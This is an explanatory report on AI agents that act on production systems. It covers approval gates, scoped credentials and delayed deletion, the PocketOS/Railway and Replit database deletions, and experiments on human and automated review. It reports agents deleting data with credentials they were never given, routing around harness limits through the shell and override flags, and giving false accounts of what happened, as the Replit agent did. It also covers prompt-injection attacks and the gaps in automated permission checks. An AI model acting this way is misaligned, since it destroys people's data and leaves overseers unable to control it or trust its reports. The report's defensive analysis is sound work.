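A person may also act on bad advice. In March 2026, Amazon said that one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to systems that let a user error spread too far, and said none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) relays a different account from the Financial Times, which saw an internal document listing "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. That reference was deleted before staff met to discuss the document.

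A similar incident at Meta that month began when an engineer asked an internal agent to analyze a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on the company forum without approval, as The Information first reported, and an employee followed the advice. According to The Verge's account in the AI Incident Database, employees then had unauthorized access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said nobody mishandled user data. In both cases, the person had permissions the agent lacked. Advice on a risky change therefore needs a source and a date that the reader can check, and the system being changed needs its own limits.

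### From reading to acting

A team can move an agent from reading to acting in four steps. The table lists what the team should find out before each step. It draws partly on measures that Du and colleagues have proposed but not yet applied across their facility.

| Step | What the agent does | What to measure before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Diagnoses real cases in the background | How many diagnoses experts confirm; how often it names a cause without evidence; whether it reports missing data |
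| Proposal | Shows staff a finding and an exact change, which a person may carry out | How many proposals staff accept, correct or reject, and why; how much time they save |
| Action with approval | Carries out the change once a person approves it | Whether the action matched the proposal; whether the service recovered; whether staff could reverse the change |
| Action alone | Carries out specified kinds of change on specified systems | Repeat incidents, failed recoveries, and whether it still hands over when evidence is missing |

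AURA is at the proposal step. Azure SRE Agent can operate at any of the last three steps because it has separate settings for permissions and approval. Permissions determine which systems it can reach. In Review mode it proposes an action and waits for approval, while in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterward. In one Microsoft demonstration, the agent offered three ways to restore access to a database and described the speed and security of each. The presenter approved the fastest, which enabled public network access and was meant for quick repairs outside production. A reviewer can weigh that choice only if the proposal includes the drawbacks.

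Microsoft recommends keeping the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then automating the kinds of action that staff consistently approve. The number of cases matters more than the number of weeks, because a short run of good proposals can miss a rare failure. If none of *n* independent proposals is harmful, the true rate of harmful proposals could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. That is 5 percent after 60 proposals and 1 percent after 300. A 5 percent risk may be acceptable for restarting a test server, but not for deleting customer records. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize harmful proposals, which later experiments call into question.

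Tests also need to cover cases where the agent's information is incomplete and it has to stop. Azure SRE Agent once had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its resources. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent matched the case to an earlier one where the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. Its approval policy did not intercept the action. A team can test for this by disabling a data source on a test system. Microsoft's guide for read-only agents includes a similar exercise, in which staff stop part of a web server, fill a disk or pause log collection, then check whether the agent cites the right records.

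The settings also need checking at each step. Azure SRE Agent starts in Review mode, but its incident-response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous mode. Even in Review mode, the approval buttons cover changes to Azure systems but not emails or posts in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. Administrators can also set rules to allow a tool, ask before using it or deny it, but in Autonomous mode an "ask" rule approves the action automatically. Deny rules are therefore safer for irreversible actions, although an administrator's custom script can override even those. In August 2026, Microsoft's engineers said that in their own production use, the agent may read freely, must wait for approval before it writes, and cannot delete.

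### Where shadow mode stops working

Shadow mode suits tasks in which the agent reads and then takes one action at the end. It fails when a later step depends on an earlier write. Suppose an agent finds that a server is short of memory, restarts it, and checks the memory again to see whether the restart helped. In shadow mode, the harness blocks the restart. If the harness tells the agent this, the agent may try something it would never have tried in production. If the harness falsely reports success, the agent will see that memory is still low and conclude that the restart failed. In both cases, the log after the first write describes events that would not have happened in a live run.

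At the Advanced Photon Source, this problem can arise even in diagnosis. Some measurements come too fast to store continuously, so the data exists only after someone triggers a recording. In one investigation, an agent looking for the source of an unwanted 60-hertz motion in the beam set up and fired the trigger, then searched the recorded waveforms. In shadow mode, it would have had no waveforms to search. The agent found one magnet power supply with a much stronger signal than the others, and staff scheduled that supply for inspection.

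The simplest remedy is to score a shadow run only up to its first write. To test the later steps, the team needs somewhere for the write to take effect. A cloned repository works for code, because the agent can edit a file and then read the result. For a chemical plant, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses a digital twin, a simulation that starts from the plant's current state. An external validator applies the agent's proposed action in the simulation and rejects it if, for example, the cooling system could not reach the requested temperature. After a set number of rejected proposals, a conventional safety procedure takes over. The test is only as accurate as the simulation. In proposal mode, a person can instead carry out the first action on the real system and let the agent continue from the actual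 result.

### When actions move equipment

The Advanced Photon Source circulates electrons around a ring to produce X-rays, which scientists use at experimental stations called beamlines. At one beamline, a scientist asked an agent to scan around the center of a boundary visible in earlier images of a sample. The agent fitted a line to the boundary, calculated the center's coordinates and made one call to a scanning tool. A mistake in such a call can move a motor, open a shutter or expose a sample to the beam. Radiation damage to a sample is irreversible, unlike a bad pull request, which AURA's engineers can discard.

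Du and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection. Firmware or control software should enforce limits on movement, speed and exposure, and reject any command outside them. A gateway between the agents and the control system can make every channel read-only except those a task needs to change. The harness should require a person to confirm any consequential or irreversible action. The operator must be able to override the agent immediately, and the facility's existing protection systems still take precedence.

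Locks keep two clients from controlling the same instrument at once, even when each sends valid commands. Only the client holding the lock may move the instrument, and other requests wait or fail. The lock should record its owner, expire safely if that owner crashes, and let an operator revoke it. It also has to cover every route to the instrument, including other agents, scripts and operators' screens.

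One of the facility's tool servers, BAIT MCP, implements such a lock by sending all commands through a queue that can run only one operation on the equipment at a time. An agent can read a motor's position during a scan, but the queue rejects commands to move the motor until the scan ends. The queue cannot detect commands from a program that bypasses it, or an operator moving the motor by hand. BAIT MCP also has no confirmation step, because its developers wanted approval handled in the harness, where the operator is. If a team connects a harness without that step, the agent can move equipment without review.

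The accelerator that supplies the beamlines is harder to divide up because it has a single control system with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on it. Most of the agents' work there is read-only, such as counting two years of failures in the beam position monitors to decide which to repair first. Where an agent may write, the software checks each command against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each one. For now, the facility allows agents to act only in well-defined measurement procedures.

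Du and colleagues describe working deployments, but they do not report how often a lock, limit or confirmation stopped a harmful command. They justify these controls mainly by engineering judgment and by how serious a mistake could be. They also acknowledge that the accelerator software cannot yet arbitrate between two agents that try to control the same subsystem. Tight restrictions on write access have kept this from causing practical problems, but the facility will need a solution before it gives more agents permission to act.

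## A coding agent deletes a production database: PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent working on a routine task in the company's test environment deleted PocketOS's production database, using a credential that nobody had meant to give it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and Railway, the company that hosted the database, each published an account. They agree on which command deleted the data but disagree about who should have prevented it.

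### From a routine task to a lost Saturday

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the only first-hand account of what led up to the deletion. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, an environment for testing changes before release, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database's files. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool. The agent then sent a single volumeDelete request to Railway's API. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to reach a kill switch.

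Both parties give the same command and say that Railway's API executed it immediately. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, adds that the token had account scope, the broadest kind Railway issues. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, but he presumably got this from Crane, since Railway could see only the request that reached its servers.

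Crane and Abdelwahab give different accounts of the backups. Crane could find none less than three months old, and he blamed Railway for storing a volume's backups in the volume itself. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

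According to Crane, PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, so customers could use the software, but without the reservations or signups made since. After more than 30 hours, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* instead describes a 30-hour outage.

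On April 27 he posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all of it back. The recovery came too late for Saturday's rentals.

### Why the agent's "confession" is not evidence of the cause

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this reply as the agent's testimony.

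A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by continuing the text it has been given. When the agent explained the deletion, that text probably included the safety rules, the command and a question from an owner who had just lost his data. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation, whatever led to the command. The model also has no private record of its earlier decision and can reread only what the harness has kept in the conversation.

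The agent's reply is still useful as a lead. Crane says the rules it quotes match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. One prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the reply applied the rule to something it did not literally cover. The other quoted rule, against guessing, is too general to say which actions need checking. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a model defying a clear prohibition than Crane suggests. It better supports the conclusion that a written list of prohibited actions will have gaps.

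To find the cause, an engineer would check the tool-call log for what the agent had read about the volume, then rerun the task repeatedly in a sandbox, changing details such as the wording of a rule or the error message about the credentials.

### Replit's code freeze

An agent's own account of a deletion can be misleading, as an earlier case shows. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, a service for building and hosting software, deleted a production database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. He had told it to change nothing because of a code freeze. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. According to Fortune (2025), he later said that he should have challenged the agent's account.

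The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the database. Switching the agent to a read-only role until Lemkin ended the freeze would have enforced the freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases. He said Replit was also working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing their code. Separation is not enough by itself. PocketOS already had a staging environment, but its agent could still reach production because the token it found also worked in production.

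### Who should have limited the token

Crane mainly complains that Railway hid how much the token could do. He had created it for domains, and says he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete production volumes. He describes every Railway token as "effectively root", with unlimited power. He also objects that the API asked for no confirmation, even though Railway was encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its platform. He partly blames Cursor too, because it advertises guardrails against destructive commands. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

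Railway argues that its API carried out a request with a valid token, as customers' deployment scripts rely on it to do. Abdelwahab also says a narrower token was available, but concedes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy from August 2025, already describes project tokens that work in only one environment, so Crane was wrong to say that tokens could not be limited in this way. He was right that they could not be limited to particular operations. Railway's *Public API*, as it stood in December 2026, describes no dashboard token that can change domains but not delete volumes. Project tokens also don't work with every command. In the forum thread *RAILWAY_TOKEN not working on cli*, kamihouse learned that a project token could not run the commands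 they needed, and solved the problem by creating an account token. Customers who run into this have a practical reason to choose the most powerful token.

PocketOS also bears some responsibility. It left a token where its agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane does not say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command before running it.

### Limiting what a credential can do

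Railway has four levels of credential. The last column estimates what would have happened if the agent had found each kind.

| Credential | What it reaches | Likely result in the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | The deletion goes through, as it did |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | The deletion goes through if the production database is in that workspace |
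| Project token | One environment in one project | Railway refuses if the token is for staging, but probably obeys if it is for production |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects that the user selects, at a chosen level of access | Railway should refuse a token with viewer access; a stronger one may work until it expires |

A project token, the narrowest of the three types that customers can create in the dashboard, might not have prevented the deletion. Custom domains usually belong to the live service, so a token for managing them would probably have been a production token. The documentation describes no restriction that would stop such a token from also deleting the production volume. Railway would have had to limit the token by operation, as well as by project and environment, to prevent the deletion reliably.

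Limiting how long credentials last also reduces the risk from forgotten ones. The agent found a long-lived token that PocketOS had created for an earlier purpose. Railway supports OAuth, a system through which users grant other programs limited access to their accounts. The access tokens Railway issues through OAuth expire after one hour, so a copy left in a file would soon be useless. Programs that need longer access can obtain a refresh token and use it to request new access tokens, so the team must keep the refresh token out of the agent's reach. OAuth permissions are also fairly coarse. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin access, and each level allows whatever a person with that role could do.

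Railway now recommends that agents use its tool server, which keeps no tokens on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent that can also run shell commands can still bypass the server and send a request with any token it finds, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong, and the team still has to remove old tokens from the files the agent can read.

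### Making deletion reversible

Credentials will sometimes be too broad, so what happens after a deletion also matters. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before erasing a deleted volume, but its API erased the volume immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. Railway also delayed deleting the volume's backups, because an owner who loses both at once has nothing to restore. With these changes, Crane could have undone the deletion as soon as he noticed it, and he was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

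Railway's dashboard also has staged changes. It collects proposed changes, such as removing a database, shows the user what would be different, and applies them only when the user deploys them. When a user restores a backup, Railway attaches the restored data as a new volume and keeps the old one, so a mistaken restoration does not destroy the current data. Staging prevents damage only if the reviewer notices the problem, while delayed deletion gives the owner time to undo a deletion that everyone missed.

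Requests on Railway's forum show the limits of the delay:

- **The window closes.** A customer who had deleted a project in early May 2026 asked for help too late. In the thread *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a Railway employee replied that the project was past recovery.
- **Data can disappear from an intact volume.** docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, lost a business's bookings, customer data and financial records to a command inside the database. Because nobody had deleted the volume, the delay did not apply.
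- **Wiping differs from deleting.** The reply to muckenhammer-create, in *Production Data Loss*, suggests that the grace period does not cover a volume that the customer has wiped and kept. Railway's backup guide still warned in August 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

For the second kind of loss, a team needs backups of the data itself. Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which rebuilds a database as it was at an earlier moment. The result goes into a separate copy, so the original keeps running while staff compare the two. The customer has to turn this on beforehand. Relying on the provider's disaster backups instead would be unwise, because there are conflicting accounts of whether they exist. Around March 2026, a Railway employee told a customer in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* that, apart from the 48-hour window, the company kept no automatic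 snapshots or backups of volumes. A few weeks later, Abdelwahab wrote in the post about PocketOS that the company did keep such backups.

The same idea can protect files on a developer's own computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate store. The agent sees its edits as if they were real, but the original files stay the same until the user accepts the changes, which the agent cannot do itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if a command did something unexpected.

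Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded 99 percent of the time, as often as those without it, and interrupted the user less.

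YoloFS might have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because it can ask for the user's permission before an agent reads a sensitive file, such as one containing a token. It has to ask beforehand because reading a secret can't be undone. YoloFS could not have reversed the deletion, which happened on Railway's servers.

When deletion is delayed, the provider has to store data that the customer no longer wants, and a company may have a legal duty to erase personal data promptly. Customers therefore need a way to delete data immediately, but an agent's credentials should not allow this, because the agent could then skip the delay.

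### Would the agent simply answer "yes"?

Crane also wanted the API to require confirmation, such as typing the volume's name. But no person is present when one program calls another, so an agent that had already chosen to delete the volume could send the confirmation in its next request.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how agents get past warnings in database tools. When a tool refuses to run a dangerous command without a person present, its error message often names the option that overrides the refusal. The agent reads the message and adds the option. In one case, an agent asked to change a single field ended up dropping 87 tables, because the project's settings pointed at the production database. Madden leads engineering on Prisma, a database tool whose new version he is promoting, and he reports no failure rates. The mechanism is still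 plausible, since developers usually want an agent to follow error messages.

The objection applies to any confirmation that the agent can complete with the credentials it already has. Crane had anticipated this and asked for a confirmation that "cannot be auto-completed by an agent", such as a text message to the owner. The agent could then request the deletion but not authorize it. This works only if the agent cannot read the message. If the confirmation were sent by email, an agent with access to the owner's inbox could approve the deletion itself.

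A confirmation step can also help by providing information. If Railway had replied that the volume belonged to production and that its backups would be deleted too, the agent would have had a reason to reconsider, assuming it had mistaken the volume for a staging one. Such a warning might prevent some accidents, but not reliably. Prisma's new version ties confirmation to a specific list of changes, so approval to remove one column does not authorize the tool to empty the database. It also has no command for resetting the whole database.

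People often approve dangerous commands when asked to confirm them, and requiring human confirmation interrupts scripts that routinely delete temporary volumes. Delayed deletion has neither problem, so it is the better default for data a provider can keep for two days. Human confirmation is more useful for actions that a delay can't cover, such as permanently erasing the data before the 48 hours are up.

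### How typical the causes are

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, just before the PocketOS deletion. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 harnesses and excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

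Confirmed harm occurred in 158 cases. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm. One report can have several causes, so the counts below overlap.

| Source of the problem | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Took an action that did not match the user's intent | 130 |
| | Did not follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| | Followed instructions planted by an attacker | 21 |
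| Harness (218 reports) | A guardrail failed | 147 |
| | A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| User review (105 reports) | The user had approved actions in advance | 80 |
| | The approval request did not show what the command would do | 31 |

The PocketOS deletion fits this pattern well. The agent took an action nobody had asked for, and its written rules did not stop it. It also acted through curl, a general-purpose command for sending web requests. In 77 reports, an agent used the shell to get around limits that applied only to the harness's built-in tools. Filters on shell commands are often a poor remedy, because many different commands have the same effect. A filter for the usual file-deletion command would have missed the curl request to Railway.

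The damage was also fairly typical. Among the cases with harm or a demonstrated attack, 42 percent affected something outside the agent's project. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent involved some permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to reverse. Most users noticed the harm immediately, which suggests that delayed deletion could help, but about 10 percent found out only later. In 68 percent of cases where the agents' reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11 percent they gave a false account of what had happened.

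Similar accidents have happened since. According to the AI Incident Database, the investor Matt Shumer reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup. The agent had reportedly misread a shorthand for the directory's location. OpenAI confirmed reports of unauthorized deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

These counts don't measure how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many runs ended without a report. People are also more likely to publicize dramatic losses. The harness's share is large partly because of how the study assigned causes. When a model makes a harmful mistake and nothing blocks it, the lack of a safeguard can count as a harness failure. The study is more useful for identifying recurring weaknesses than for ranking them.

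A public report can also be wrong about whether an agent was involved. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, notes that the claim came from unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it. According to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, TV4 investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the season needed a new edit, and TV4 postponed the premiere from November to 2027.

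## Do people catch a dangerous command? Experiments on human approval

An approval gate can require the human confirmation that Crane wanted before a deletion, but even when the gate works as designed, the person may approve the deletion. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often people refuse requests they should refuse, with results ranging from 14 to 76 percent. The experiments differed in how rare the bad requests were, how clearly the software described them and what else the reviewer was trying to do.

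### How a gate holds an action

When the model requests a tool call, the harness checks the call against a policy that sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether staff could reverse them in time. The harness then runs, refuses or holds the call.

To hold a call, the harness pauses the run, stores the exact request (the tool, its arguments and its target) and shows it to a reviewer. If the reviewer approves, the harness runs the stored request instead of asking the model to write it again, because the second version might differ. If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way or stop.

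*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends another check if the arguments change after the review. The data the arguments refer to can change too. Suppose a reviewer approves sending report.csv, and the agent then rewrites the file. The command is still the same, but it now sends something the reviewer never saw. The harness can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, and canceling the approval if the fingerprint no longer matches.

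The gate has to be in the harness, since an instruction to "confirm before acting" leaves the model to decide when to ask. A simple policy could look like this:

| Kind of action | In the agent's own workspace | On live systems, or affecting other people |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Passes | Passes for ordinary records; waits for secrets and private data |
| A change that staff can reverse | Passes | Passes if the change is small and staff receive a notice; otherwise waits |
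| An irreversible action | Waits | Waits for someone who knows the system |
| Sending secrets outside the company, turning off logs or changing the agent's own permissions | Refused | Refused |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a scientific computing platform. Agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. The user must approve every computing job, and also any edit elsewhere in their home directory, because such an edit could change the agent's own permissions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends notifying the user of medium-risk actions, such as saving a draft email, while the run continues. Delayed deletion can also allow an action that would otherwise need approval to go ahead without it.

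### One dangerous command in a session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to need its users' approval to run most commands. In auto mode, a second language model makes these decisions instead, blocking actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

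Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on whether people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

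The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after approving many of them. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the result, and a shorter session would have helped only a little.

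Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how much a person would have added as a second line of defense. Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, or 5 percent. If people and the automated check had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the check were evidently harder for people too, so a team can't assume that two reviewers will catch much more than one.

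A system can reach a high block rate by blocking everything, so the number of harmless commands it blocks also matters. Anthropic does not report that number for auto mode in this experiment. The best figure comes from its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees.

### Approval in real work

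Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design. A more informative figure is that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

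Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. This supports the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

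One weakness of the experiment is that the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about their usual practice with coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. The share was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so developers who were careful with code were not reliably careful with commands.

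Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review. These findings are self-reported, but they make it hard to dismiss the testers' behavior as a product of the laboratory.

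### What the automated check misses

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and fewer interruptions make it more attractive. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the experiment, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirmations but notes that the check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about attacks that plant instructions in what the agent reads. He gives the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a small utility before running the tests. The command looks ordinary, but the utility steals data.

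In Anthropic's own, less favorable test in March 2026, auto mode let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not approved overwriting the code's history.

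Some of those misses result from reducing interruptions. Auto mode first applies a quick filter that leans toward blocking, then rechecks whatever the filter flagged. The second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raised the share of missed actions from 6.6 to 17 percent.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three automated checks on requests that left the limits of the task unclear. They used 128 tasks from a benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built for *Measuring the Permission Gate* to stress-test auto mode. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files but does not mention that other people's files must stay.

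| Coding agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These figures look far worse than Anthropic's, but the test was much harder. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so the checks could only guess. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence specifying which owner, component and environment the agent could touch, the checks missed between 8 and 26 percent of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. The agents then repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence and proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

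The added sentence serves as a task contract. It left nothing out because it came from the benchmark's answer key, but a contract that a team writes for itself will have gaps. The result also suggests that human reviewers can have an advantage, because people who approve their own agent's actions usually know whose files they meant. They can use that knowledge if the approval prompt shows whose files the agent is about to delete.

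Codex's remaining mistakes also suggest that an automated gate meant to enforce a task contract should hold unauthorized changes even when they look minor. Codex's check rates both how clearly the user authorized an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorized, mostly because the damage looked small or reversible.

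Some commands do not contain enough information for anyone to judge them. The command "make clean" deletes whatever a file in the project specifies, which could be temporary files or the entire source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Caper that first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access. An automated approver then reviews which files the command read or changed. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

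The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for contained hidden destructive code. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the tasks with Claude Code's auto mode, which was set up with a different company's model as the checker. With Caper in its place, harm occurred in 6.9 percent, and Caper blocked only 2 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. A human reviewer could use the same kind of report. Like YoloFS, however, Caper cannot undo an action on someone else's servers, and it cannot rehearse one there either.

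If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or ends the process if the run is unattended. Asking people to step in when something may really be wrong uses their attention better than a stream of routine prompts. Anthropic gives no figure for how often people refuse at that point.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A study in which people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands casts some doubt on that advice. The advice could be right if reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system well, but the study did not test those conditions.

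### Seven overreaching actions out of 18

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited US residents who did not work in the software industry. The 113 people in the final analysis supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

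The 34 participants who reviewed every action individually refused 59.6 percent of the overreaching ones and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. This group refused 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions, so removing nearly half of the prompts did not make them stricter. That figure measures people's decisions, unlike the 89 percent for Claude Code's auto mode, which made the decisions itself.

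The rate also depends on what counts as overreach. Among participants who had to approve each action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful, but only 21 percent allowed a public post announcing that the user was traveling. Excluding the airport call, they refused 68 percent of the overreaching actions.

Several differences could explain why these participants refused about 60 percent and Anthropic's testers 13.6 percent:

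- **Frequency.** In Yan's study, 39 percent of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. A tester who saw one dangerous command among 50 prompts met a rate of 2 percent.
- **The reviewer's job.** Yan told participants to make decisions as though supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study, and the prompts interrupted their work.
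- **Wording.** Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. A shell command can take some effort to understand even for a programmer.
- **Length.** Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions. Since Anthropic's testers already refused few commands early on, length is unlikely to be the main reason.

No experiment has yet varied these one at a time. The frequency of unsafe requests can't be the whole explanation, because half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, yet reviewers with a conventional prompt refused only 45 percent of the unsafe ones. Refusal rates measured with frequent unsafe requests are probably too optimistic for a production agent. A good agent will make few dangerous requests, so its reviewers will be in much the same position as Anthropic's testers.

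### Why standing rules protected less

The 35 people in Yan's third group set rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information), they chose whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first or could never act. One would expect this to protect them better, since they could think about the limits without an assistant waiting for an answer.

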